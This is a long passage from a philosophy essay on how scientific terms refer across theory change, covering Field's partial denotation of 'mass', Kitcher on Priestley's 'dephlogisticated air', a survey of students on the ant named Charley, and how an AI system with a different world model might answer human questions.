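where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. For a gas of N separate atoms, the typical size of the fluctuations, as a fraction of the average energy, is √(2/(3N)). Four grams of helium contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, which makes the fraction about one part in a trillion. The older physicists were wrong to ignore the fluctuations, but there was no other quantity close by that they could have been measuring instead. Norton concludes that "temperature" kept its referent.

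Norton makes the same argument about "mass". Newton's and Einstein's theories give the Moon practically the same mass, so he concludes that both refer to its actual mass. His argument is weaker here, because physicists can distinguish a body's rest mass, which does not depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed. At the Moon's orbital speed of about a kilometre per second, the two differ by about six parts in a trillion. The discrepancy with temperature was a small error in the description of one quantity, but this one is a small difference between two quantities, either of which a Newtonian might have been measuring. Field built his account of partial denotation on the example of mass.

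According to Norton, whether people see a dense or a sparse space of possible referents depends on whether they are already realists or antirealists. Realists think that science describes a world that exists independently of theories, and they tend to find few possible referents. Antirealists think that theories partly construct the things they describe, so any change of theory can produce a new referent. If Norton is right, neither side is likely to persuade the other. However, a realist can admit that some words have closely competing referents and others don't. For example, someone who believes DNA is real can still accept that several sorts of DNA segment have a claim to the word "gene".

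Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, offers a way to check for rivals one word at a time. He starts from the idea, developed by Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis, that a theoretical term is short for a description. To define "atom", a philosopher takes the defining assumptions about atoms and replaces the word with a variable, x. "Atom" then refers to the one kind of thing that makes the assumptions true, if there is exactly one. But nobody can say precisely which assumptions belong in the definition, so Papineau sorts them into "yes", "perhaps" and "no". For example, "atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate" might be a "yes", and "atoms have nuclei" might be a "perhaps".

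The vagueness of this list does no harm if the "yes" assumptions are true of only one kind of thing and the "perhaps" assumptions are true of it as well. The word then refers to the same thing however many of the "perhaps" assumptions someone includes. Papineau thinks this is normal, but he gives examples of two ways it can fail. For "gene" and "mass", the "yes" assumptions are true of more than one thing. For "caloric", something may satisfy the "yes" assumptions, but nothing satisfies the "perhaps" assumption that caloric is a fluid, so it is unclear whether the word refers at all.

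The wax fails in the second way, because neither the lump nor the two blocks that went into it satisfy everything people assume about objects. Papineau is probably right that such failures are unusual, since people would notice and repair a word that kept causing trouble. But that gives us confidence only about the kinds of situations people have already met. Someone asking an AI system about a new technology or an unfamiliar material has less reason to expect both conditions to hold.

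### What Priestley was talking about

In 1774 the chemist Joseph Priestley heated mercuric oxide with focused sunlight and collected the gas that came off. A candle burned in it with a strikingly strong flame, and he judged it "five or six times better than common air" for breathing. Priestley believed that burning and breathing release phlogiston into the air. He reasoned that air with no phlogiston would have the most room for more, and called his gas "dephlogisticated air". Chemists now call it oxygen. Since phlogiston doesn't exist, nothing fits the description of air with its phlogiston removed.

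No single referent easily suits everything Priestley said about "dephlogisticated air". If the phrase never referred to anything, his report that a candle burned strongly in it was not true, although he watched it happen. If it always referred to oxygen, he was talking about oxygen even when he was only working out what air without phlogiston would be like. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed that different utterances of the same phrase can refer differently. On his account, the phrase referred to oxygen when Priestley was reporting his experiments and meant the gas in the jar, but to nothing when he meant whatever fits the description "air without phlogiston".

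Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, places this in a general theory. Each use of a term goes back to an event that connected the term to the world, such as someone isolating a sample or laying down a description. A community usually accepts several such events for one term, and Kitcher calls the set of them the term's *reference potential*. When scientists speak, they want to refer to what others refer to, to pick out natural kinds, and to refer to something they can specify. These aims can conflict, and which one takes priority varies by occasion. To find out what an utterance referred to, a historian looks for the best explanation of why the speaker said it, assuming that the speaker's beliefs and desires were connected to the world in much the same way as ours.

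On this view, Kuhn and Feyerabend were right that old and new terms often have different reference potentials. But a modern chemist can still say, in modern words, what each of Priestley's utterances was about. The third step of the argument doesn't follow, because some utterances can share a referent even if the two theories connect their terms to the world in different ways.

Critics have asked what decides which of Priestley's utterances were about the gas and which about the description. Our knowledge that the jar held oxygen can't decide it, because Kitcher's rule requires historians to explain Priestley's words by what Priestley thought. The contents of the jar can't decide it alone, because of the qua problem. A defender of Kitcher could appeal to what Priestley would have said if someone had explained modern chemistry to him, but we may not be able to find that out, and it is unclear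 why it should settle what he was referring to in 1774. The critics conclude that in many of the interesting cases there is about as much reason to say that a term referred as to say that it didn't, so either answer is arbitrary.

This objection is strongest when a sentence refers to a particular gas and also uses phlogiston theory to explain how that gas behaves. Priestley wrote that air is fit for breathing to the extent that it can take up phlogiston from the lungs. If he said this about dephlogisticated air while holding up the jar, he was doing both. The objection is less convincing for a plain report about a candle.

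Hao defends this part of Kitcher's view with an account of reference that combines causes and descriptions. For a term to refer to something unobservable, whoever introduces it must have in mind an exactly true description of how the thing produces the observed effects, and under what conditions. Hao lets scientists give the conditions as instructions for building and running the experiment, which can be correct even if their theory is wrong. Priestley's method of making oxygen, for example, still works. Early physicists believed that an electron always has a definite position and momentum. Quantum mechanics contradicts this, but their detectors were too coarse to show the difference, so the belief was good enough under those conditions. Phlogiston is different because no experimental setup will make a burning body give off a substance that causes combustion.

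Hao explains Priestley's two uses with an example from Keith Donnellan. A guest at a party sees a man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" She has asked about that man even if his glass contains water. The chairman of a teetotallers' union, who has only heard a rumour that someone is drinking a martini, can ask the same question, but if the rumour is false he hasn't asked about anyone. Priestley was like the chairman before he isolated the gas, and like the guest when he described his experiments. Hao partly agrees with the critics, accepting that some of Priestley's other utterances may be ambiguous because his intentions were.

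Hao's account covers only unobservable scientific entities, so it was not designed for "object" or "harm". It would also have difficulty with the wax. Suppose the packer includes an instruction to keep the bag cool. Every statement she makes about the "objects" inside can then be exactly true both of the pieces that move together and of the pieces that went in together. Stating the conditions helps ensure that something fits her description, but more than one thing may fit it.

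Most philosophers think that "phlogiston" never referred to anything, but some disagree. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that phlogiston theory correctly described part of the world's causal structure, and that some of its central terms can count as referring. Phlogiston theorists had recognised, for example, that burning and rusting are processes of the same kind. For Ladyman, though, realism about science does not depend on whether such terms referred. Lewowicz (2009), in *The Purloined Referent*, holds that "phlogiston" referred all along to fire matter, and that Lavoisier dropped the word but kept the substance under the name "caloric". Anyone who doubts that fire matter exists can accept this history and conclude that neither word referred.

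The old reports can still be useful despite these disagreements. *Reference, Natural Kinds and Elements* points out that "dephlogisticated air" translated almost exactly into the other names for oxygen, although the word "dephlogisticated" had no equivalent in the new chemistry. Likewise, a question can be translatable into a new theory even if one of its words, taken alone, is not.

### Whose theory fixes the question

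The argument from the 1960s was about two scientists with rival theories, each speaking for themselves. When a person questions an AI system, only the person is asking. Suppose a court asks an astronomer whether the sun had risen when a car hit a cyclist. The phrase comes from a time when people thought the sun went round the earth. The astronomer doesn't believe this, but she can truthfully answer "yes". She uses her own theory to work out the answer, while ordinary English determines what the court is asking.

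Papineau points out that people can use a term in its old sense without believing the theory behind it. A modern chemist who says "there is no phlogiston" means by "phlogiston" what its supporters meant, or she would not be contradicting them. As with the customs officer's question about the bag, human usage fixes what the words in the question refer to. The AI system's theory never gave them their reference, so a shift in that theory does not change it, and the second premise of the argument can be true without leading to the third step.

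There is an exception when people rely on others to say what a word applies to. Kitcher admits that he can't tell a weasel from a stoat, but he can still refer to weasels because he belongs to a community with experts who can. If biologists came to treat an AI system as the final authority on what counts as a gene, its categories would begin to fix what people mean by "gene", and a change in those categories could change what people are asking when they use the word. The curators of RNAcentral use a trained model to group transcripts into genes, but they are still some way from giving it that authority, because people sorted the examples it learned from.

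Even when human usage fixes the question, the system's discoveries can show that usage had left something open. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, prepared for a colloquium in 1986, Kuhn imagines two students learning the word "mass". One learns that mass is what makes a body hard to accelerate, so for him it is part of the word's meaning that force equals mass times acceleration. He later learns the law of gravity as an observed fact. The other learns that mass is what makes bodies attract each other, and then finds out by experiment how force is related to acceleration. The two agree about the mass of everything they measure.

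Suppose astronomers then find that the Moon's orbit does not fit the theory. The first student can consider changing the law of gravity but not the law of acceleration, and the reverse is true of the second. They had learned the word in different ways, but this made no difference while observations fit the theory. If an AI system had found the anomaly instead, it would only have revealed a difference that already existed.

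### Learning a vocabulary without translating it

By the time of that paper, Kuhn had narrowed his use of *incommensurable* to mean that two theories cannot both be fully translated into any common language. He also held that anyone can learn to understand the other language with enough effort. A historian reading Aristotle's physics finds passages about motion that make no sense until she realises that the word translated as "motion" covers any change of condition, including a leaf's change from green to brown. She has then learned part of Aristotle's language, but she may still be unable to put his sentences into modern English without changing whether they are true.

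Kuhn's most useful example for questions is "water". Putnam had argued that the word referred to H₂O in 1750 just as it does now. But H₂O can also be ice or steam, and Kuhn replied that for chemists in 1750 water was essentially a liquid. They classified substances largely as solids, liquids or gases, and didn't accept until the 1780s that one substance could be all three. Suppose a chemist in 1750 asks whether there is water in a pipe that has frozen solid. Someone who replaces "water" with "H₂O" will answer "yes", but on Kuhn's account the right answer is "no".

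Translation seems easy here, since a modern chemist can say "liquid H₂O". Kuhn allowed this but thought it brings new difficulties. Once a kind needs two essential properties, someone has to explain why it does not need three or four. The phrase also stops working at water's critical point, about 374 °C and 218 times atmospheric pressure, where liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. Neither difficulty matters much for practical questions, because "liquid H₂O" gives the right answer for the frozen pipe and for almost any other pipe that a chemist in 1750 could have asked about.

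Kuhn's later view therefore gives little support to the fourth step of the argument. Someone who has learned the chemistry of 1750 can answer the question about the pipe by that chemistry's standards, even if no modern word exactly matches its "water". An AI system that had learned human vocabulary could do the same with our questions, and the overseer could also learn some of the system's categories. Kuhn added that people who command two vocabularies must keep them apart, and that everyone in the conversation must know which one is in use. A system that mixed its own "water" with the chemist's could give an answer true in its own vocabulary but false in his.

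Kitcher thought that a later speaker can go through old utterances and say what each one referred to. Kuhn thought this was not always possible, because scientists learn many of their words in groups, and each word's reference depends on its relation to the others. When scientists revise a whole group together, as chemists did in the 1780s, some old statements have no equivalent in the new vocabulary. The old vocabulary also gives no clear answer in situations its users thought impossible, as when naturalists first met an animal that lays eggs and suckles its young and had to decide whether it was a mammal. Kuhn thought that such a case leads people to change the vocabulary, and that they then answer a slightly different question.

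### Whether the system's own words refer

So far I have assumed that the system's answer is about something. Kitcher says that a speaker who has no intention of using words as others do is more like a parrot, and refers to nothing. Hao repeats Putnam's example of monkeys who hit typewriter keys and happen to produce a perfect description of trees. The description is not about trees, because nothing connects the monkeys' typing with any tree.

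Unlike the monkeys, a language model learned "tree" from text by people who had seen trees, so its use of the word has a causal history that leads back to trees. On a purely causal theory, this may be enough for its word to refer to trees. On Kitcher's view, the model also needs something like an intention to use the word as we do. It is debatable whether training a model to continue human text, and then to answer helpfully, gives it such an intention.

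An overseer can make some progress without settling this. She can treat the AI's "yes" as a sentence of her own language and ask whether it is true, much as she can read a thermometer without assuming that the mercury means anything. She needs to know which features of the world the answers depend on, and whether her question was about those features. Labelled training examples can leave this open, just as pointing at samples does.

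Even intending to use "object" exactly as English speakers do would not solve the problem of the wax, because their usage supports both counts.

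## Partial denotation and the rules for assigning truth values

If English usage supports both ways of counting the wax, it is arbitrary to say that "object" denotes just one of the two candidates. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field suggested letting a word stand in a weaker relation to both. His example was "mass" in Newton's physics. He wanted to show that much of what Newton said about mass was true, even if no fact settles which quantity the word stood for.

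### Field's argument about mass

The two quantities with a claim to the name are rest mass, also called *proper mass*, and *relativistic mass*, which increases with a body's speed according to the formula

M = m/√(1 − v²/c²)

where m is the proper mass, v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. The two are equal when the body is at rest, and M grows without limit as v approaches c.

Ryan (2002), in *Feyerabend and incommensurability*, sets out Field's argument using Newton's claims about mass. Newton held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true of relativistic mass but not of proper mass. He also held that a body has the same mass at any speed, which is true of proper mass but not of relativistic mass. Whichever quantity we take Newton's "mass" to denote, one of these central claims is true and the other is false. Field saw no basis for preferring either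 quantity.

Many other claims about mass are true on both choices. Suppose a Newtonian weighs an object carefully on a pan balance and reports that its mass is between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms. The object is at rest, so the two quantities have the same value. It is also true on both choices that accelerating a body from one given velocity to another takes more force if its mass is greater. Field thought that claims like these were true when Newtonians made them, although nobody had yet distinguished the two quantities.

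Field held that Newton's word "mass" *partially denoted* both proper mass and relativistic mass and fully denoted neither, because nothing in Newton's usage determined which one it referred to. Ryan points out that Field distinguished this from ambiguity. A lecturer today might use "mass" for proper mass on Monday and for relativistic mass on Tuesday, but on each day she means one of them. Newton's word partially denoted both every time he used it.

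To find out whether a sentence containing such a term is true, Field looks at all of its readings:

- The sentence is true if it is true on every reading.
- It is false if it is false on every reading.
- Otherwise it is neither true nor false.

Logicians call this approach *supervaluation*. A yes-or-no question is determinate exactly when Field's rule makes the matching sentence true or false.

One consequence is that the truth values of a sentence's parts no longer settle whether the whole is true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "Mass does not change with speed" are each neither true nor false. Joining them with "and" gives a false sentence, because each reading of "mass" makes one half false. Joining them with "or" gives a true sentence, because each reading makes one half true. To evaluate either combination, we have to go back to the readings.

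We may also need to choose the candidates for different words together. A later paper by Field, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Imagine some English speakers who lose contact with everyone else, invent complex numbers by themselves, and call the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\\". We call these roots i and −i. The two roots behave in exactly the same way, so nothing settles which of them "/" stands for. But these speakers say that each is the negative of the other, so a reading can make "/" stand for i and "\\" for −i, or the reverse, but it can't make both stand for i. On either permitted reading, the product of the two is 1. If we chose a candidate for each symbol separately, we would also allow readings on which the product is −1, and the theorem that it is 1 would no longer be true.

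The same applies to the wax. If someone asks how many objects are in the bag and then what their average weight is, both answers should use the same way of counting.

### How often the two masses give different answers

The gap between the two masses is large for a fast electron. Suppose one passes through a laboratory at 0.8c. Its proper mass is 9.11 × 10⁻³¹ kg. The square root in the formula is √(1 − 0.64), or 0.6, so its relativistic mass is

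9.11 × 10⁻³¹ ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.52 × 10⁻³⁰ kg

"Is its mass above 1.2 × 10⁻³⁰ kg?" has the answer "no" if mass is proper mass and "yes" if it is relativistic mass. Under Field's rule, it has no determinate answer for someone who uses "mass" as Newton did. Such a question is indeterminate only if the limit falls between the two values. The answer is "yes" for a limit of 9 × 10⁻³¹ kg, which both values exceed, and "no" for a limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kg, which neither reaches.

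Few questions about the mass of ordinary bodies are indeterminate, because their relativistic mass and proper mass are almost equal. The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 km/s, one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, relativistic mass exceeds proper mass by a fraction of about v²/2c², or 5 parts in a billion. For a one-kilogram bag of sugar, the difference is 5 micrograms. A question about the sugar would be indeterminate only if its answer depended on those 5 micrograms, and cooking doesn't require that precision.

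The comparison also depends on the frame of reference. The sugar is moving at 30 km/s relative to the Sun but is at rest relative to the kitchen, and in the kitchen's frame the two masses are equal. Someone who chooses the relativistic reading therefore also has to specify a frame, as does someone who asks whether two lightning strikes were simultaneous.

### Refinement and new candidates

Once scientists notice that a term has several candidate referents, they can change how they use it. Field called such a change a *refinement* if the term afterwards partially denotes only some of the things it partially denoted before. "Mass" went through what he called a double refinement, because physicists ended up with one expression for each candidate. Papineau similarly recommends tightening the definition of an indeterminate term once someone has detected the indeterminacy.

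Under Field's rule, refinement can settle open questions but cannot overturn determinate answers, because a sentence that is true of every candidate is still true of those that remain. If physicists decide to use "mass" for proper mass alone, the answer about the electron and the limit of 1.2 × 10⁻³⁰ kg changes from "neither" to "no", but the pan-balance report remains true.

Discovery can work in the opposite direction, by revealing candidates that nobody knew about. Field thought that many current scientific terms are indeterminate too, and Ryan reports that Papineau based an objection on this in 1979. Field checks Newton's sentences against proper mass and relativistic mass. If those terms are themselves indeterminate, a sentence that is true on both readings may still be false on another that nobody has checked. Papineau concluded that there is no reason to expect any statement to be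 determinately true or false.

Ryan accepts this objection, but I think it proves less than Papineau claimed. Suppose future physicists find that "proper mass" covers two quantities that differ by one part in a billion. The object on the balance will still have a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms on both readings, unless its mass is almost exactly at one end of that range. The new candidates would have to fit existing measurements, so they could not differ much on questions those measurements had answered. Papineau's argument does show that a verdict of "determinate" is provisional, and this matters more for a question unlike any that people have tested.

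### Was Newton's "mass" indeterminate?

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in 1977 that "mass" had never been indeterminate. According to Ryan's summary, they argued that Newton referred to proper mass, and that modern physicists do too, so the word isn't even ambiguous today. They accepted that partial denotation is possible in principle but denied that "mass" was a case of it.

They have some support from Newton, who defined mass in the *Principia* (1687) as the quantity of matter in a body. Throwing a stone does not put more matter into it, so proper mass seems to fit his definition better than relativistic mass does. Norton reports that Feyerabend contrasted mass in classical physics, which is a property of the body itself, with mass in relativity, which depends on the body's relation to a frame. Only relativistic mass depends on the frame.

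Modern usage supports the same conclusion. Brown (2007) writes in *On the concept of mass in relativity* that "relativistic mass" had been in decline for the previous fifteen years, and that its opponents call proper mass simply "mass". Einstein also came to dislike the idea, writing in a letter discussed in Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* that it is "not proper" to speak of the relativistic mass of a moving body.

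Field could reply that these are recommendations by people who already knew about the distinction. Physicists may have had good reasons to keep the word "mass" for proper mass, but their choice in the twentieth century is weak evidence of what the word denoted in the seventeenth. On Field's account, that choice refined the word's denotation.

The argument from Newton's definition is stronger, but proper mass does not behave quite like a quantity of matter either. Suppose someone heats a sealed flask containing four grams of helium by 100 °C. The atoms move faster, and the proper mass of the gas as a whole rises by about 14 trillionths of a gram, although no atom has entered the flask and each atom's proper mass is unchanged. A Newtonian would expect the mass of the gas to equal the sum of its atoms' masses. In the flask's frame, it equals the sum of their relativistic masses, which is greater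 than the sum of their proper masses. Newton also defined a body's "quantity of motion" by its velocity and its quantity of matter together, and that definition fits relativistic mass.

I think proper mass fits Newton's usage somewhat better overall. It is unclear whether that is enough to make the word refer to proper mass, because neither side has a precise answer to how much better a candidate has to fit than its nearest rival.

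Even if Earman and Fine are right about "mass", Field has other examples, such as "heavier than" as people used it before Newton, which his later paper discusses. These people did not distinguish an object's mass from its weight, the force with which gravity pulls on it. Nearly everything they compared was at the Earth's surface, where the object with more mass almost always has more weight too. But a 10-kilogram toolbox on the Moon has twice the mass of a 5-kilogram dog on Earth and weighs only about 16 newtons, while the dog weighs about 49. Field thinks there is no fact about whether the toolbox is "heavier than" the dog in the old sense. If both were in the same place, the toolbox would be heavier on either reading.

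Field considers the possibility that "heavier than" stood for neither relation. It would then have stood for nothing, since no third relation is a better candidate. That seems to imply that nobody before Newton said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another, which Field finds hard to accept. He concludes that the term "sort of stood for" both relations. Kitcher wrote in 1978 that he had found no convincing example in the history of science that needed Field's idea, but Stanford and Kitcher gave one in 2000, as Ryan notes.

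### Fred's ants

Field's rule is only one way to evaluate sentences with several readings. A story by the philosopher Joseph Camp makes the alternatives easier to compare, and Frost-Arnold and Beebe use a version of it in *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language*. Fred buys an ant colony in a box, and the shopkeeper tells him that every colony has many small ants but only one big one. While unpacking the box, Fred announces that he will call the big ant "Charley". He does not know that the box contains two big ants, Ant A and Ant B.

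Some philosophers hold that a name has to pick out exactly one thing. On that view, Fred tried to introduce a name and failed. Camp concludes that nothing Fred says with "Charley" is true or false. Others have argued that simple sentences are false when they contain a name that picks out nothing, such as "Vulcan". The same rule could apply to a name that picks out more than one thing. An advantage of this rule is that every sentence is either true or false.

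Both rules have the awkward result that neither "Charley is an ant" nor "Charley is Charley" is true. If all simple sentences about Charley are false, their negations are true, which is fine for "Charley is not an elephant" but less so for "Charley is not an ant". Someone who prefers "neither true nor false" can avoid this by saying that the negations are also neither true nor false, but then "Charley is not an elephant" isn't true either.

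Field's rule handles these examples better. "Charley is an ant" is true, because it is true of both ants, and "Charley weighs over 100 kilograms" is false. But if Ant A is eating and Ant B is not, "Charley is eating" is neither true nor false, even if Fred says it while watching Ant A eat.

Someone who wants Fred's remark to be true can appeal to context and say that his word refers to whichever ant he is looking at, A or B. Kitcher's treatment of Priestley is one version of this approach. Its main weakness is that nobody has worked out which features of a situation determine what the word refers to, or what to say when Fred thinks about Charley while the lid is on the box.

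The last group of rules requires less for truth. Christina McLeish proposed in 2006 that a sentence is true if it is true on at least one reading, and false only if it is false on all of them. David Lewis (1982) and Graham Priest (1995) used the same condition for truth, but counted a sentence as false if it is false on at least one reading. So when only Ant A is eating, "Charley is eating" is true under McLeish's rule, and both true and false under Lewis and Priest's. Frost-Arnold and Beebe point out that counting a sentence as both true and false makes sense of people who answer an ambiguous question with "Well, yes and no".

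### From a grape and a raisin to both

The rules differ most in how they affect reasoning. Imagine that each of the big ants had a single meal yesterday, a grape for Ant A and a raisin for Ant B. Fred saw both meals, but he thinks the two ants are a single ant called Charley. Today he says that Charley ate a grape and Charley ate a raisin, so Charley ate both. Fred's argument is faulty, because neither ant ate both.

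| Rule | "Charley is Ant A" | "Charley ate a grape" and "Charley ate a raisin", taken separately | "Charley ate both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false (Camp) | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Always false | False | False | False |
| True on every reading (Field) | Neither | Neither | False |
| Settled by context | Depends on the occasion | True, if Fred means the ant he saw each time | Not true |
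| True on at least one reading (McLeish) | True | True | False |
| True on at least one reading, false on at least one (Lewis and Priest) | Both | Both | Both |

Under Field's rule, Fred's argument is valid, but neither premise is true, so the argument's validity does not guarantee a true conclusion. The result is still odd, because the conclusion is false although neither premise is false.

If context settles what "Charley" refers to, both premises can be true, but Fred mistakenly uses the word in two senses within one argument. He would repeat the mistake whenever he combined observations of different ants, so Frost-Arnold and Beebe think that this approach interprets his statements charitably but his reasoning uncharitably. A defender could say that a word keeps the same reference throughout an argument, but then at least one premise is untrue, and nothing about the situation favours one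 ant over the other as the referent. The defender could also say that "Charley" refers to neither ant in this argument. But it is hard to see when Fred could refer to an ant if he can't refer to one that he saw eating a grape.

McLeish accepts that, on her rule, two true statements can have a false conjunction. She also accepts that "Charley ate a grape" and "Charley did not eat a grape" are both true. Lewis and Priest avoid the first problem by working out the value of an "and" sentence from its two halves, so "Charley ate both" is both true and false, like its two halves.

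But both versions invalidate an even more basic kind of inference, from "if P then Q" and P to Q. Logicians often count "if P then Q" as true whenever P is false. "If Charley ate a grape, Charley is an elephant" is then true on the reading where Charley is Ant B, which ate no grape. "Charley ate a grape" is true on the other reading. The inference leads from these two statements to "Charley is an elephant", which is false on both readings.

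The rules also differ in how well their verdicts hold up when a name's reference is refined. Suppose Fred learns about the second ant and decides to keep the name "Charley" for Ant B. If only Ant A was eating, Field's rule gave "Charley is eating" no truth value, so no verdict has to be withdrawn. McLeish's rule made the sentence true, but after the refinement it is false. The rule that all such sentences are false has a similar problem, because it made "Charley is an ant" false, and that sentence is now true.

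### A repair for identity sentences

"Charley is Ant A" is a problem for Field's rule. The sentence is neither true nor false under the rule, because it is true on one reading and false on the other. The same goes for "Charley is Ant B". But if both were true, Ant A would be Ant B, which is definitely false. Frost-Arnold and Beebe think it would be more natural to call "Charley is Ant A" false. They argue that if "Charley" refers to anything, it seems to refer to two things, which can't be identical to one thing.

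In 2008, Greg Frost-Arnold suggested a repair that adds a special rule for identity statements. If exactly one of the two names has several candidate referents, the statement is false. "Charley is Ant A" and "Charley is Ant B" are then both false. "Charley is Charley" is still true, because the special rule does not apply when both names have several candidate referents.

The repair also makes it true that nothing is identical to Charley. Some people find this right, but others will find it strange because there are two large ants in the box. The repair also treats identity differently from every other relation. It makes "Charley is Ant A" false without our checking any readings, though we still have to check every reading to evaluate "Charley is next to the water dish".

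### A single reading that nothing identifies

Field's approach and its rivals all assume that Fred's usage and the facts about the ants leave the reference of "Charley" open in some way. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the opposite view about vague words, thinks there is always a hidden fact about where they apply. Field's later paper discusses an argument for this view. Applied to the ants, the argument starts from the premise that either Charley is eating or he isn't. If he is, it is a fact that he is, and if he isn't, it is a fact that he isn't. So there is a fact either way, even if nobody can discover it.

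Someone who accepts Field's 1973 rule can agree with the first step, because "Charley is eating or Charley is not eating" is true on both readings. They can reject the second step, because even on the reading where Charley is Ant A, Fred's usage does not settle that this reading is correct.

Field calls the hidden-fact view "beyond belief". He mainly objects that it loses the difference between a fact nobody can discover and a question with no factual answer. He points out that nearly everyone has taken Lorentz and Einstein to disagree about something substantive, although both accepted that no experiment could reveal a true time. He finds it very hard to believe that people before Newton meant one of mass and weight rather than the other, but that nobody can know which.

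Hannes Leitgeb looks for a position between Williamson's and Field's in *Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy*. He takes Ramsey's idea of replacing a theoretical term with a variable, which Papineau used for "atom", and applies it to "the intended interpretation", a phrase logicians use when they define truth for a language. He assumes that an acceptable interpretation exists and uses it to define truth in the usual way, without claiming that usage or anything else singles it out. His example is the square root sign for real numbers, which mathematicians define only for numbers that aren't negative. Under a rule like Field's, "The square root of −4 is 2" is neither true nor false. Leitgeb holds that it is one or the other, but that the facts do not determine which. His approach has the advantage of keeping all of ordinary logic, including the principle that an "or" sentence is true only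 if one of its halves is. In Fred's case, it would mean that "Charley is eating" is true or false and that his reasoning about the grape and the raisin is valid, so one of his premises must be false. But a friend who wants to know which premise is false cannot find out from Leitgeb's theory, because the facts do not determine that either.

### What 214 students said about Charley

Several of these arguments rely on which sentences sound true or false, so Frost-Arnold and Beebe tested this on people with no theory to defend. They gave the story to 214 undergraduates at a large public university in the north-eastern United States. For each of a series of sentences, the students could answer true, false, both or neither, or say that they didn't know or couldn't tell. They also said whether "Charley" refers to one of the large ants, both of them, or nothing.

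The researchers used the sentence "Ant A and Ant B are one and the same ant" to check that the students had understood the story. About a fifth got it wrong and were excluded, which left about 167 people.

The researchers also split the students into two groups. One group learned that Ant A was eating and Ant B was not, and then judged the sentence "Charley is eating now". The other group read that Fred said "Charley is eating" while watching Ant A eat, with Ant B out of sight, and then judged whether what he said was true.

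| Sentence | True | False | Both | Neither | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Charley is an ant" | 82.4% | 3.6% | 10.3% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| "Charley is Charley" | 76.2% | 1.2% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| "Charley is Ant A" | 16.2% | 3.6% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 31.1% |
| "Charley is eating now" | 20.9% | 1.2% | 32.6% | 18.6% | 26.7% |
| "Charley is eating", said by Fred while watching Ant A | 35.1% | 2.6% | 33.8% | 15.6% | 13.0% |

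The students largely agreed about sentences that have the same truth value on every reading. Most said that Charley is an ant, and 86.8 per cent said it is false that Charley is an elephant. This is strong evidence that they did not regard "Charley" as a name that fails to refer. Only 9.1 per cent said that it refers to nothing.

The students showed no such agreement where the readings differ. No more than a third of them gave the same answer to "Charley is eating now", and fewer than a fifth gave Field's answer, "neither". The repaired version of his rule makes "Charley is Ant A" false, which Frost-Arnold and Beebe had described as the intuitive answer, but only 3.6 per cent of the students called it false.

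More students said "true" when they read about Fred watching Ant A, as the appeal to context predicts. But the share rose only from 21 to 35 per cent, with about 80 students in each group, so chance could explain a good part of the increase.

The students' answers varied partly because they disagreed about what the name referred to. Of those who said it refers to both ants, 69 per cent said that "Charley is eating now" is both true and false. Of those who said it refers to one ant, only 17 per cent gave that answer, and 38 per cent, the largest share, said they didn't know or couldn't tell. Perhaps they thought that Charley was one particular ant but couldn't tell from the story which one. If so, their view was closer to Williamson's than to Field's.

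Frost-Arnold and Beebe then gave each theory a score, which is the average percentage of students who chose the answer it predicts:

| Theory | Score |
|---|---|
| Settled by context | 68.0% or 56.8%, depending on the scoring |
| True on at least one reading (Lewis and Priest) | 54.8% |
| True on every reading (Field) | 53.2% |
| True on at least one reading (McLeish) | 52.8% |
| Field's rule with Frost-Arnold's repair | 49.6% |
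| Neither true nor false (three versions) | 9.1% to 12.4% |
| Always false | 11.1% |

The large gap between the last two rows and the others is the clearest result. The differences among the leading theories are less impressive. The theories that allow some sentences about Charley to be true make the same predictions on six of the eleven questions. The appeal to context is also too vague to give a single prediction on several of the others, so Frost-Arnold and Beebe allowed it two answers on each. Counting the students who chose either answer gives 68.0 per cent, and averaging the two gives 56.8 per cent. They prefer the first method, but it rewards the theory for being vague. With the second, the theory's lead over Lewis and Priest's rule is small enough to be due to chance.

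Much of the remaining difference comes from the question of what "Charley" refers to. 62.8 per cent of the students said one ant, while Field's rule and the "at least one" rules predict "both". Without that question, the stricter score for context, the one for Lewis and Priest, and the one for Field's original rule are all between 55 and 58 per cent.

Frost-Arnold and Beebe also make a slip in scoring the repaired rule. They count it as predicting that "Charley is Ant A" and "Charley is not Ant A" are both false, but if the first is false, the second should be true. Correcting this would lower the rule's score to about 48.5 per cent. They make a similar slip with McLeish's rule, and correcting it would lower that rule's score by about a point. Neither correction changes the order of the theories.

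It is unclear how far the results apply to other words. Fred introduced the name "Charley" with a description that happened to fit two ants. Frost-Arnold and Beebe suggest a variation in which he gives no description, sees Ant A only in the mornings and Ant B only in the evenings, and calls whichever one he sees "Charley". They think people might judge this case the same way, but they did not test it. "Mass" and "object" differ more from "Charley", since they are general words that whole communities have used for a long time, often as part of theories.

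The students, unlike Fred, had also read that there were two large ants, so they were in the position of a modern physicist judging Newton rather than that of Newton. And popular opinion can't settle which rule is best for reasoning, because the students' answers don't fit any standard rule. While 76.2 per cent said that "Charley is Charley" is true, only 62.8 per cent said that "Charley is not Charley" is false.

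## Answering human questions from a different world model

The students who judged Fred's sentences about Charley had read the facts in English, but an AI system that represents a bag of wax as thousands of small parts has to translate before it can say how many objects are in the bag. Paul Christiano worked out a simple mathematical version of this problem. He does not believe people think the way it describes, but he expects the same difficulty in more realistic cases.

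### Two world models and a map

In Christiano's set-up, the human's world model has four parts:

- S is the set of possible histories of the world, described in human terms. A history might list some rigid objects and say where each one is at every moment.
- P gives each history a probability. It covers how things are likely to start (fish are probably in the ocean) and how they are likely to change (most histories roughly obey Newton's laws).
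- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- O is a function that says what someone would observe in each history.

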